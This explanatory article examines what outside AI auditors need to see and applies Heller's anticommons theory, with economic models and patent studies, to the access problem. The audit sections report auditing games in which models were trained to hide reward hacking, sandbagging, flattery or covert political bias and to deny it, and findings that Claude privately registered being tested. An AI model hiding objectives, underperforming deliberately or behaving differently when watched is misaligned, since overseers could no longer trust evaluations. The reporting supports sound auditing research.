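# Third-party AI audits and the anticommons problem: who can block access to weights, training data and deployment logs

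## What would an outside AI auditor need to see, and what is an anticommons?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by someone who did not build the system. The auditor tests the system, reads records of how the company made and runs it, and reports whether the company's claims about it are accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Accountants do this for company finances, and independent laboratories do it for toys and electronics. AI auditing is new, and much of what an auditor would want to examine is private.

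The developer, meaning the company that trains a model and decides how to release it, controls most of that private material, but other parties have an interest in some of it. Publishers supply text for training, cloud companies store and run the models, and customers enter confidential documents into them. An auditor may therefore need several permissions. Needing many separate permissions can cause a problem that the American law professor Michael Heller named the tragedy of the anticommons in 1998. Whether AI auditing has this problem or a simpler one depends first on what an auditor needs to see.

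### Weights, training data and deployment logs

A trained language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well and gives the kind of answers its developer wants. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, train it further, and record its internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Benjamin Bucknall, Alan Chan and colleagues, lists what this allows an auditor to do: attack the model more strongly, interpret its workings more thoroughly, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on chosen examples. Access to the weights therefore helps answer questions such as whether a modest amount of extra training would make a model dangerous, or whether its internal activity contains something that its answers leave out.

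Training data is the text, code, images and human feedback that the model learned from. An auditor with access to it can check whether it included the questions from a standard test, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than skill. The auditor can also check whether the developer used personal or copyrighted material, and may be able to trace where an odd behaviour came from.

Deployment logs are stored records of what users and software asked a model and what it answered or did. They provide evidence of actual use, which tests can only imitate. Brundage and colleagues mention attackers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Someone testing the model one conversation at a time would see nothing wrong with any piece, but the combined logs from all the accounts might reveal the project.

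Answering some questions requires two of these materials. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used it to look for signs that Claude believed it was being tested, including cases where Claude never wrote this down. The signs appeared in 26% of transcripts on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, according to Dubach (2026) in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. They appeared in fewer than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. This comparison matters to anyone who relies on test results, and making it required both the weights and a store of real conversations. Those conversations came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

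An auditor of the whole company would ask for more: source code, internal risk assessments, incident reports, minutes of meetings, interviews with staff.

### How deep access can go

Brundage and colleagues sort these permissions into four types. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. White-box access includes all of this and adds the weights, the architecture and the full internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access is separate and covers relevant training data, training details, source code, documentation, logs and organisational records, as well as custom fine-tuning and "helpful-only" models, which are versions without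 the usual refusals.

Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes training data. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it, but the paper's own list of access levels does not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also uses the narrower definition, under which an auditor can view the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data. The narrower definition is better for tracing permissions because training data has outside suppliers, while weights mostly do not.

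*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also notes that, leaving aside the cost of computing, the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. This explains much of the reluctance to grant access. Even modest access, such as seeing word probabilities, can let a skilled outsider infer a model's size and parts of its design (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

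Charnock and colleagues propose a different scheme that treats model access, information about the model, and time separately. Their lowest level combines black-box access with minimal information, and their highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Time before release can range from none to more than 20 working days. Time matters in its own right because an auditor who has the weights for three days may learn less than one who has an ordinary interface for three months. More time also guards against false alarms, because the auditor can repeat tests and fix faulty ones.

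How much an auditor needs to see depends on the conclusion it wants to support. Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions for four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, after three weeks with an interface to the model, an auditor could report finding no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. One level up, it could report that it had reproduced the developer's own capability tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure. At the highest level, the auditor would vouch for the developer even if the developer were trying hard to cheat. It would need to inspect training data, weights and the configuration of deployed systems, with tamper-evident logging across the infrastructure and inspections at short notice. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that nobody could yet carry out such an audit.

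*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. These views can both be right, although the papers' titles suggest more disagreement. Researchers have started to measure how much the deeper levels of access add.

### What auditors found with different tools

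In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden flaw into a model and another group, which does not know the flaw, tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a habit of reward hacking, or exploiting faults in how its training was scored to get high scores. They trained it further to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the result alone doesn't show how much was due to the teams' access and how much to their skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, though ten models and a single team of auditors are too few to establish a detection rate.

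Human players also cannot play twice, because they know the answer after the first round. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) avoided this problem by using AI agents instead of human auditors on the model from the Marks game.

Sheshadri and colleagues then scaled the idea up to 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta publishes, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some quietly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some turn sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation reaches specific legislation. The researchers trained half the models on sample conversations that displayed the behaviour and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator running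 on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model with one set of tools at a time and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The tools that helped most were black-box tools with a second AI system attached to write many varied prompts:

| Tool, added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
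|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The investigator supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| A white-box tool that pushes internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools did worse than these. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. The honesty tool did harm because it often led models to admit to faults they did not have, which the investigator then looked into.

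The evidence doesn't yet show that auditors can do without the weights. In one group of models, ordinary chat exposed the scepticism about regulation in 1 run of 16, while a tool that describes internal activity in words exposed it in 14 and two of the prompting tools exposed it in 15. The investigator also used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of the text-continuation tool, it never used it. The best "black-box" tools also need more access than that term suggests, because the auditor must be able to drop the chat format or write the start of the model's answer. A developer that serves a closed model decides whether its interface allows either.

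None of the 13 set-ups in the comparison gave the investigator any training data, although for half of the models that data included documents describing the hidden behaviour outright. An auditor who could search those documents might have found the behaviour quickly. Real training data seldom describes hidden behaviour so directly, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

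A more recent white-box method is Anthropic's tool for translating a model's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic tested it in an auditing game it had used before, with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target. Dubach reports that agents with the tool won only 12 to 15% of the time, but this was four to five times the rate for rival methods. They could win even without the target's training data, so access to a model's internals can sometimes substitute for access to its training data.

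Taken together, the games suggest that access to weights helps auditors find some hidden behaviours, and that good prompting uncovers a surprising share of the rest. They don't measure how useful deployment logs are, because a model built for a game has no customers and so no logs of customer use.

### Heller's anticommons

An anticommons, as Heller defined it in a 1998 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, is a scarce resource from which several owners can each exclude others, while none of them has an effective privilege of using it. As a result, people underuse it. An unmanaged commons has the reverse problem: people overuse it because many may use it and nobody may shut the others out. In a fishery, for example, each fisher gains from taking one more catch, everyone shares the loss, and the stock collapses. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, a later essay by Heller for general readers,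 extends the term to every case where too many people with the power to refuse keep something valuable from being made or used.

His original case was Moscow in the early 1990s, where shops stood empty while metal kiosks on the pavement in front of them were full of goods. Merchants stayed outside because the transition from socialism had divided the rights over each shop among several parties. Different parties could hold the rights to sell the shop, receive the proceeds of a sale, lease it out, collect the rent, decide its use, and occupy it. The holders included enterprises, workers' collectives, privatisation agencies, and local, regional and federal governments. A workers' collective might have the right to occupy a shop, for instance, while government bodies controlled its sale and lease. A merchant who wanted to open there needed the consent of every holder, while a kiosk took far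 less agreement.

An anticommons requires more than one owner who can block use. A landlord who locks up a shop that he owns outright may be wasting it, but a tenant has only one person to persuade, so Heller's theory has little to add. When there are several owners, the remedy depends on how many there are. Heller uses "group exclusion" for cases where a limited number of owners can block each other, and he thinks markets, cooperation and regulation can all help. In "full exclusion" the number of possible blockers is unlimited, and he argues that the state must either take over the fragmented rights or create a way for people to bundle them. Training data could be closer to group exclusion if it came under a handful of contracts, or to full exclusion if it came from millions of web pages. James Buchanan and Yong Yoon later built a formal economic model of the anticommons.

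Most underuse leaves no trace, unlike an empty shop behind a busy kiosk. Heller gives the example of a line of drug research blocked by dozens of patent owners, which is hard to spot because companies do not advertise the cures they abandon. An audit that never took place is equally hard to count, and its absence is not always underuse, which means use below the level at which the total benefit still exceeds the total cost. Audits are expensive, and for some models and some questions they would not be worth the money. Brundage and colleagues put the lightest of their four levels at very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement and the two deepest at several million dollars a year.

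### Who has a claim on each material

Applying Heller's idea to AI audits requires an equivalent of his list of rights over a Moscow shop. Brundage and colleagues name three legal limits on what an auditor may see. Privacy law restricts access to some data sets, trade-secret protection constrains what a company can share widely, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from certain information. Contracts with suppliers and customers can add more limits. Each party below has some claim, strong or weak.

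| Material | Parties with a claim | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | Ownership, trade secrecy, control of the systems that run the model |
| | The cloud host, whose computers store or run the model | Physical custody, terms of service |
| | Governments | Export controls, national security |
| Training data | The developer | Trade secrecy in the selection and preparation of the data |
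| | Data licensors, who let the developer train on their material under a contract | Terms of the licence |
| | Copyright owners without a contract | Copyright |
| | People whose personal details are in the data | Privacy law |
| Deployment logs | The developer | Control of the records, trade secrecy |
| | Business customers | Confidentiality terms, including "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no inputs or outputs |
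| | Individual users | Privacy law, consent settings |
| | The cloud host, where it sells access to the model | Custody of the records, its own contracts with customers |

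## Why can many separate vetoes leave something underused?

Economists have found several ways in which splitting the right to refuse access to a resource among many parties can reduce its use. The mechanism depends on whether the holders sell their permission, bargain over it, or just answer yes or no. The resource can still be fully used if every holder consents, either freely or for a small fee.

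### When each holder sets a price

*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) illustrates the anticommons with a car park. A vacant lot lies next to a village, and the other parking is a mile away. One person has the right to issue green permits for the lot, and another has the right to issue red ones. A driver needs one of each to park, and each issuer sets a price without consulting the other.

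Suppose drivers fill 100 − P spaces when the permits cost P in total, so that a total price of 30 brings in 70 cars. A single owner of the lot would earn P × (100 − P), which reaches its maximum of 2,500 at a price of 50, compared with 2,400 at either 40 or 60. The owner therefore charges 50, and 50 cars park.

Now give the right to refuse to four people, each selling a permit of a different colour. One of them charges p, and the other three charge S between them. The number of cars is 100 − S − p, so this holder earns p × (100 − S − p). If she raises her price by a small amount, she gains that amount from every car that still comes, but some cars stay away and she loses p on each of those. The gain and the loss balance when the number of cars equals her price:

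100 − S − p = p, so p = (100 − S) / 2

The other three face the same choice and set the same price, so S = 3p. Substituting gives 2p = 100 − 3p, so p = 20. Each driver therefore pays 80 in total, and only 20 cars park. The four holders together earn 1,600, 900 less than the single owner earned.

So everyone is worse off, yet no holder can earn more by changing only her own price. If she moves from 20 to 21, or down to 19, she earns 399 instead of 400. If she halves her price to 10, ten more cars come but she earns only 300, while the other three holders' combined revenue rises from 1,200 to 1,800. She doesn't make the cut because she would bear its whole cost and the others would get the benefit.

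The same steps work for any number of holders. Buchanan and Yoon write the demand line as P = a − bQ, where Q is the number of cars, a is the price at which nobody parks, and b is how fast the price must fall to attract another car. With n holders, they find:

- each holder charges a / (n + 1)
- the number of cars is (a/b) / (n + 1)
- joint revenue is n(a²/b) / (n + 1)²

Setting a = 100 and b = 1 reproduces the figures for one and four holders, and gives the others in this table:

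| Holders | Price each | Total price | Cars | Joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 19 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 475 |

Each holder charges less as the number of holders grows, so each can truthfully call her own fee modest. But the total fee still rises towards 100, and use falls towards zero.

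The car park example also links this problem to the overused commons. If four people could each let in cars but none could keep the others' cars out, 80 cars would enter and each space would be worth only 20, so the lot would again yield 1,600. The two losses match exactly here, but that depends on the straight demand line.

The reason the demand line slopes determines how much of the underuse comes from having several holders. In the car park, it slopes because each extra car makes the lot less convenient for the rest. Fifty cars is then the best number, so the single owner's price does no harm. In *Fragmentation in Property*, Schulz, Parisi and Depoorter use the same mathematics for two firms that each hold a patent on one technology. There the line slopes because some manufacturers value the technology more than others. If licences cost nothing to grant, all 100 uses are worth having.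 A single owner who charges 50 prevents half of them, and four owners prevent another 30. The total value of the uses is 5,000 if all go ahead, 3,750 under one owner and 1,800 under four. The patent version is the closer match for records and data, because reading a file leaves it intact for the next person.

The order in which holders act also matters. In another example from Schulz and colleagues, an author names a royalty and a publisher then sets the price of the book. On the same scale of 100, the author asks for 50, the publisher charges 75, and 25 readers buy. Two holders who set prices at the same time charge about 67 in total and sell about 33, so acting in turn makes the pricing problem worse. However, Schulz and colleagues prove that underuse is milder when one holder moves first if the holders are choosing how much to contribute to a joint project and a larger contribution by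 one encourages the other.

### Why the user must need every permission

The number of holders alone does not cause underuse. If either a green or a red permit were enough to park, drivers would buy the cheaper one. The two issuers would then undercut each other, and adding more issuers would lower the price of parking.

In 1838 the French economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot worked out how adding sellers affects price in two cases, which *Concordance among Holdouts* (Kominers and Weyl, 2010) describes as opposites. Adding sellers pushes the price down towards cost when their goods can replace each other, but it pushes the total price up until trade stops when each seller owns one necessary part of a single good. Buchanan and Yoon compare their permits to left and right shoes sold by two separate monopolists.

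A veto also works only if it covers everyone. Buchanan and Yoon point out that a right to exclude everyone but one person is worthless, since that person could let the others in. If a user can get the same thing by another route, the veto holder can at most make the user take that route.

In many real cases, one rights holder can reduce a resource's value without making it useless. Someone with grazing rights over a field, for example, may make it less valuable to a builder. Schulz and colleagues allow for such partial dependence and treat the car park, where one permit alone is worthless, as the extreme case. In their model the loss rises with the number of pieces and with how much each piece adds to the value of the others.

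### When permission has no price

Many holders simply approve or refuse a request rather than sell permission. If four holders each agree with probability 0.9, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four agree is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With twenty holders, it is about 12%. To get a 90% chance of unanimous consent from twenty holders, each would have to agree about 99.5% of the time.

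Alternative sources raise the chance of getting every permission. Suppose the user still needs four permissions but can get each one from either of two independent sources, each with a 90% chance of agreeing. The user then has a 99% chance of getting any given permission and about a 96% chance of getting all four.

The assumption of independence matters just as much. Holders often face the same regulations, use the same standard contract or wait to see what the others do. If four holders always decide alike, they all agree to 90% of requests, and the user in effect faces one veto. If their refusals never coincide, each holder blocks a different 10% of requests, and 60% succeed. The true figure for four holders must therefore lie between 60% and 90%, and a tendency to decide alike raises it above the 66% expected under independence. For twenty holders the range is zero to 90%, so the 12% figure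 depends heavily on independence.

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky used similar arithmetic for American federal programmes, which need many approvals, and were left puzzled that any programme succeeds. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined their model, found no empirical basis for its probabilities, and concluded that it fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. The 0.9 used here is likewise an illustration, not an estimate of how often anyone consents. Users also rarely have only one chance, since they can change a refused request and ask again.

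Some veto holders have a reason to refuse every time. Buchanan and Yoon mention an entrepreneur in Sardinia who wanted to build a seaside resort with a hunting preserve. He needed permits from several regional agencies, including the tourist board and the wildlife protection agency. An official who approves a resort gets no share of its profits but may take the blame if it does damage. Suppose approval carries a 1% chance of costing the official 10,000. Her expected loss is 100 and her expected gain is zero, so she is better off refusing, even if the resort would be worth a million to others.

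A payment of slightly more than 100 would change her mind if she could accept it, but a public official usually can't. Buchanan and Yoon add that a committed opponent of a project may not care about compensation. They conclude that the ordinary pressure towards a deal may be much weaker than their model implies. One such holder can stop a project even if all the others are willing, and removing the others' vetoes would not help.

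### Holdouts and the cost of bargaining

The four permit sellers could each earn 625 instead of 400 by agreeing on a joint price of 50 and splitting the revenue. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge this in a footnote but assume that, for some reason, the parties cannot make such contracts. Their formulas therefore measure the loss when bargaining fails, but other work has to explain why it would fail when everyone stands to gain.

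One reason is that an owner may hold out, delaying or refusing a sale in order to be paid more. A property developer who needs a whole row of plots may face this problem. *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) shows that holdouts can stop a worthwhile project even when everyone knows what everything is worth and negotiating costs nothing.

Suppose a developer needs two plots for a project worth 250 when complete. Each plot is worth 100 to its owner, so the project would create a surplus of 50. One plot alone is worth nothing to the developer. The developer bargains with the owners in turn, every sale is final, and the two sides of each bargain split the gain equally.

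When the developer negotiates with the second owner, they have already paid for the first plot. That plot is worthless on its own, but adding the second makes a project worth 250. The second owner values their plot at 100, so the sale creates a gain of 150. The two split the gain equally, and the second plot sells for 175. That leaves only 75 for the first plot, whose owner won't sell for less than 100. The developer can foresee this, so they buy neither plot.

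Under these rules the developer would begin only if the project were worth at least 300. This threshold rises steeply with the number of plots. With four plots, the owners' valuations total 400, but by Miceli and Segerson's formula the developer would go ahead only if the project were worth at least 1,500. Later sellers also get higher prices than earlier ones, which gives each owner a reason to wait.

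The developer can avoid this problem by keeping the right to cancel earlier purchases if a later one falls through, or by buying options, which fix a price now and let the developer decide later whether to buy. The second owner then no longer has the advantage of facing a buyer who is already committed. The developer and both owners share the surplus of 50 equally, so each owner receives about 117 and the project goes ahead. The problem therefore comes more from the commitment to earlier deals than from the order of the talks. Someone whose permission takes effect only if all the others consent has much less to gain by negotiating last.

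Contracts of this kind don't help if owners can hide how much they would lose by agreeing. Imagine 1,000 owners, each equally likely to lose nothing or 10, where only the owner knows which. A project worth 7,000 would almost certainly be worthwhile, since the real losses should total about 5,000. But every owner can claim to lose 10, and one claim among a thousand hardly affects whether the project goes ahead. A buyer who needs everyone's consent would therefore have to pay 10,000, more than the project is worth.

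Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that when everyone must agree and each person's valuation is private and independent of the others', the chance of reaching a worthwhile agreement falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that agreement would be best. Some owners refuse because the offer is less than what they would lose. The legal scholar Steven Shavell calls them honest holdouts. An outsider can't tell them apart from owners who are bluffing.

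Kominers and Weyl accept that no procedure can fully protect each seller's right to refuse and also reach the efficient result. They propose a compromise in which each seller is entitled to a predetermined share of the buyer's offer. The group can still turn down the offer, but a seller who wants to influence the decision must pay a tax equal to the harm this does to the other sellers.

Dealing with even willing holders takes time. Suppose a use is worth 100, each request costs 2 in staff time and legal fees, and each holder independently agrees with probability 0.9. With four holders, a user who stops at the first refusal can expect to spend about 7 for a 66% chance of success, which is a good bet. With twenty, the user can expect to spend about 18 for a 12% chance of gaining 100. A sensible user would not make the first request, so there would be no refusal to record.

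Splitting rights is also easier than recombining them. A single owner can divide a property alone, but reuniting it takes the consent of at least two parties. Schulz and colleagues argue that excessive division therefore tends to last and accumulate, while an owner who has divided too little can correct that later. They suggest this as one explanation for old legal rules that end a right after long disuse.

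### Five tests of an anticommons

These results suggest what to look for before blaming underuse on scattered vetoes.

1. **Several independent holders.** Four subsidiaries that take orders from one head office are a single holder.
2. **Each can exclude in practice.** A legal right that its owner never enforces stops nobody. A party with physical control may be able to refuse without any legal right.
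3. **The user needs each permission.** If another source, or another form of the same material, would do as well, the holder lacks a veto.
4. **No cheap way exists to assemble the permissions.** A joint price, a standard licence or a set of conditional contracts may solve the problem at little cost.
5. **The use would occur if one party held every right.** If a sole owner would also refuse, the number of holders is not the cause.

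The fifth test is the hardest to apply because it concerns a situation that doesn't exist. It is also easy to overlook, since a long list of possible objectors looks like an explanation. In the patent example, ownership itself reduced the number of uses from 100 to 50, and dividing it into four rights reduced the number further to 20. Combining those rights would restore 30 uses, but the other 50 would still be lost. Vetoes may also block some uses that should be blocked. Buchanan and Yoon grant that environmental agencies have stopped harmful developments as well as valuable ones.

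An anticommons does not always end in tragedy. Heller wrote only that a resource with too many excluders is "prone to underuse". He said that collecting the scattered rights into something usable can be "brutal and slow", but owners sometimes manage it. The four permit sellers would each earn 225 more under a joint price, which gives them a reason to try.

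## Has the anticommons prediction held up when tested?

Heller's best-known prediction, made in a 1998 article in *Science* with the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg, was that a biologist might soon need licences from so many patent owners that useful projects would be delayed, become too expensive or never start. Universities and companies were then patenting genes, proteins and laboratory techniques that biologists needed for further research. The number of patents granted to American universities did grow quickly, from 434 in 1983 to 3,259 in 2003.

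Economists and sociologists who tested the prediction mostly found less damage than Heller and Eisenberg feared, and much of the damage they found involved a single owner. Biologists had more trouble getting materials from other laboratories than getting permission to use patents.

### Scientists who ignored patents

John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen reported 70 interviews about patents on research tools in a chapter of *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003). They spoke to people at universities, biotechnology firms and drug companies, including lawyers and licensing staff. They found that researchers could usually get the knowledge they needed. Some took out licences, but many just used the tool without asking, often unaware that it was patented. Academics commonly believed that the law exempted research, but an American court ruled in *Madey v. Duke* (2002) that it gave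 them no general exemption.

That ruling prompted a larger survey. *Where Excludability Matters* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2007) reports answers collected in late 2004 from 414 randomly chosen academic biomedical researchers. Only 5% regularly checked whether anyone had patented what they were using. Universities had warned 22% of the respondents to be careful about patents, but the warning made little difference. Of those who received it, 5.9% checked, compared with 4.5% of the rest.

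Of the 381 people who answered a question about using patented knowledge, 32 believed they had done so in the previous two years. Four of them changed their approach because of difficulty getting access, and five were delayed by more than a month. Nobody abandoned a line of research. Of the 23 people who answered a question about cost, 22 had paid the owners nothing and the other had paid at most $100.

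A survey of this kind could miss projects that patents had discouraged at the start, so Walsh and colleagues asked about the last major project that each researcher had seriously considered and then dropped. Lack of money was an important reason for 62%, lack of time for 60%, and too many patents for 3%. But 19% of people developing drugs said that freedom from patents had been important in choosing their latest project, compared with 5% of those doing basic research.

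These figures show that patents rarely stopped academics, but not that academics could easily have collected every permission the law required, since most never tried. The response rate was 40%, and although 8% of respondents said they were using something patented, Walsh and colleagues suspect the true share was higher. Heller and Eisenberg were also mainly concerned with commercial projects, where people pay more attention to patents. In a separate sample of industry scientists, 60% checked for them.

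### Requests for materials

Biologists also need physical things that other laboratories have, such as cell lines, proteins and genetically modified mice. About 15% of the requests in the survey were for information, data or software. The same researchers reported very different experiences with patents and with these requests:

| | Patented knowledge | Materials and data |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who asked for permission or supply in two years | 6% | about 75% |
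| Delays of more than a month | about 1% of researchers | 8% of requests, while negotiating terms |
| Projects abandoned | none | just over one a year for every ten researchers, from refusals by other academics |

Nineteen percent of the academics did not receive the last material they had requested. Requests to industry failed 33% of the time, and requests to other academics failed 18% of the time. Academics who supplied materials said they had turned down only 6% of requests from colleagues, but people tend to remember their own refusals less well than other people's. The true rate between academics is probably between 6% and 18%.

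A patent on the material made no significant difference to the chance of receiving it, but competition did. The number of refusals rose by about 8% for each additional laboratory competing with the supplier's. Scientists also refused more often if they received many requests relative to their budget or had business interests in their research. Drugs were the hardest material to get, with odds of success about a tenth of those for other materials. "The problem is not patents per se," Walsh told The Scientist; he blamed competition, the wish to publish first and commercial interests.

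Researchers had difficulty working around a refusal. They rated time and cost at 4.3 out of 5 as a reason for requesting a material instead of making it, compared with 3.1 for lack of equipment or expertise and 1.6 for patents.

Suppliers who did agree to share asked for a written agreement in 42% of cases. Many of these agreements claimed rights over whatever the recipient might discover with the material, and 30% restricted publication of the results (58% among industry suppliers). Still, a supplier who asked for an agreement was willing to deal. Researchers fared worst when no agreement was ever proposed. In those cases the supplier had probably decided against sharing on any terms, so better bargaining procedures would not have helped much.

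Walsh and colleagues also looked for an anticommons where one seemed most likely. They surveyed 93 academics who worked on one of three proteins involved in cancer and immune disease. All three proteins had attracted commercial interest, with more than 760 patents for EGF, more than 90 for NF-kB and more than 60 for CTLA-4. Only three of the 93 researchers (3%) had abandoned a project because of a patent. That rate is higher than in the random sample, but with about 30 people per protein the difference could easily be chance. Refused materials remained the larger problem, as 32% of those working on NF-kB and 26% of those working on EGF failed to get the last material they had requested.

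### One patent at a time

Scientists may not notice how patents affect their choices, so other researchers have looked at what happened to published work when somebody gained or lost a right over it. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, used the delay between a discovery and its patent. A scientist can publish a result and apply for a patent on it at about the same time, but the patent office may take years to decide. Until then, other scientists can build on the published work with no patent in force.

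Murray and Stern studied 340 articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999. For 169 of them, the scientists who wrote the article also received a US patent on the same discovery, on average 37.5 months after publication. Murray and Stern tracked how often later articles cited each one before and after the patent. They compared the change with the trend for similar articles without patents, because citations fall as an article ages anyway.

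Murray and Stern found that citations to an article were 9 to 17% lower after a patent was granted on the discovery it described than they would otherwise have been. The gap widened with time, as it would if fewer people were starting projects based on the discovery. But the figures would look the same if scientists kept using the discovery and stopped citing it, perhaps to avoid drawing the patent owner's attention. Murray and Stern are cautious about what caused the decline.

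They call the decline an "anti-commons effect", which is a looser use of the term than Heller's, because each comparison concerns a single discovery and its patent rather than rights held by many owners. The same is true of their opening example, the Oncomouse, a cancer-prone mouse whose patent Harvard owned. Harvard's licensee, DuPont, demanded rights over later discoveries and a review of publications by scientists who used the mouse. A scientist who objected to those terms had to deal with only one company.

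The human genome provided a cleaner comparison. The private company Celera sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did. It had exclusive rights over its data on those genes for up to two years, until the public project resequenced them and released the results to everyone. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared later work on these genes with work on genes that had always been public. Here too, a single company held the rights, and its rights reduced subsequent research and product development by about 20 to 30%, a shortfall that persisted after they ended.

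In 2019, Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams ran a similar test on human gene patents but found no sizeable effect on later research or products. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in applications that the patent office had rejected. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others, so chance partly decides which genes are patented. The two studies covered similar genes and kinds of research, so the form of the right probably matters. Celera held its data on its own computers and set contractual terms for using it, whereas anyone could read the sequence of a patented gene.

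### When courts strike down a patent

Outside biology, the best evidence comes from lawsuits. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) studies decisions of the US appeals court that handles patent cases. A computer randomly assigns three judges to each case, and some judges invalidate patents more readily than others. Whether a patent survives therefore depends partly on chance, which lets researchers separate the effect of losing a patent from the reasons it was vulnerable.

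After a court struck down a patent, later patents cited it about 50% more often. Inventors must still cite an invalid patent if it is relevant, so the extra citations suggest new inventions that build on the old one. The extra citations began only after two years, so publicity about the case is not a good explanation for them.

The effect varied widely around the average. For most patents, losing protection had no detectable effect. The increase in citations came from computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments (which here include biotechnology). There was no increase in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. The affected fields have complex products and many separate patent owners, which is the pattern Heller's theory predicts. But the increase also came entirely from small firms citing patents that had belonged to large firms. This suggests a problem between powerful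 owners and small users, regardless of how many other owners there are.

The size of the increase also fits poorly with a theory based on dozens of vetoes. In the car park example, removing one of *n* permit sellers raises use by 1/*n*, which is 50% with two sellers but only 5% with twenty. If twenty patents had stood in the way, striking down one should have made little difference. This is only a rough check, since citations differ from parking spaces, but it suggests that many of the other patents in these fields were cheap to license or easy to ignore.

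Galasso and Schankerman also model how one patent can block a later invention. Suppose the invention costs 60 to develop and is worth either 80 or 100. Two firms could develop it and know its value, but the owner of the earlier patent does not. The owner will license only one firm and makes a single offer. The firm will always accept a fee of 20, but it will accept a fee of 40 only if the invention is worth 100.

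If the owner thinks there is a 70% chance of the higher value, a fee of 40 brings in 28 on average, which is better than a certain 20. The owner therefore asks for 40, and the invention goes ahead only 70% of the time. If the owner thinks the chance is 40%, the same fee brings in only 16 on average. The owner therefore asks for 20, and the invention always goes ahead.

Without the earlier patent, each firm risks the other developing the invention first. In the model, both firms sometimes stay out for this reason, and the invention goes ahead about 90% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second. The patent therefore does harm in the first case and good in the second. The harm arises because a single owner cannot tell how much the user could pay.

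### Did anyone test fragmentation itself?

Heller's claim is about the number of owners, but few of these studies vary that number. In a 2006 laboratory experiment that did, Ben Depoorter and Sven Vanneste asked participants to price separate parts of a divided property. They found that dividing it raised the total price, as the economic models predict. In an experiment, however, the organiser decides that the buyer needs every part. Real users can look for a substitute or share a licence. They can also carry on without permission, which the surveys suggest scientists often did.

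Critics of the theory have relied on this gap between the models and scientists' behaviour. Richard Epstein and Bruce Kuhlik, in a 2004 essay for the Cato Institute, accepted that anticommons problems arise in other settings but disputed how far they affect patents. Noonan (2009), writing on a patent law blog, argued that the problem rarely affects academic scientists and that Murray and Stern's paper showed that the idea had little substance. That goes too far, since a loss of 9 to 17% would amount to a great deal of research if it held across biology. *Whither the Research Anticommons?*, a later review of changes in patent law, research funding and surveys of scientists, concluded that the predicted anticommons had not appeared to any significant extent but that the matter still deserved watching.

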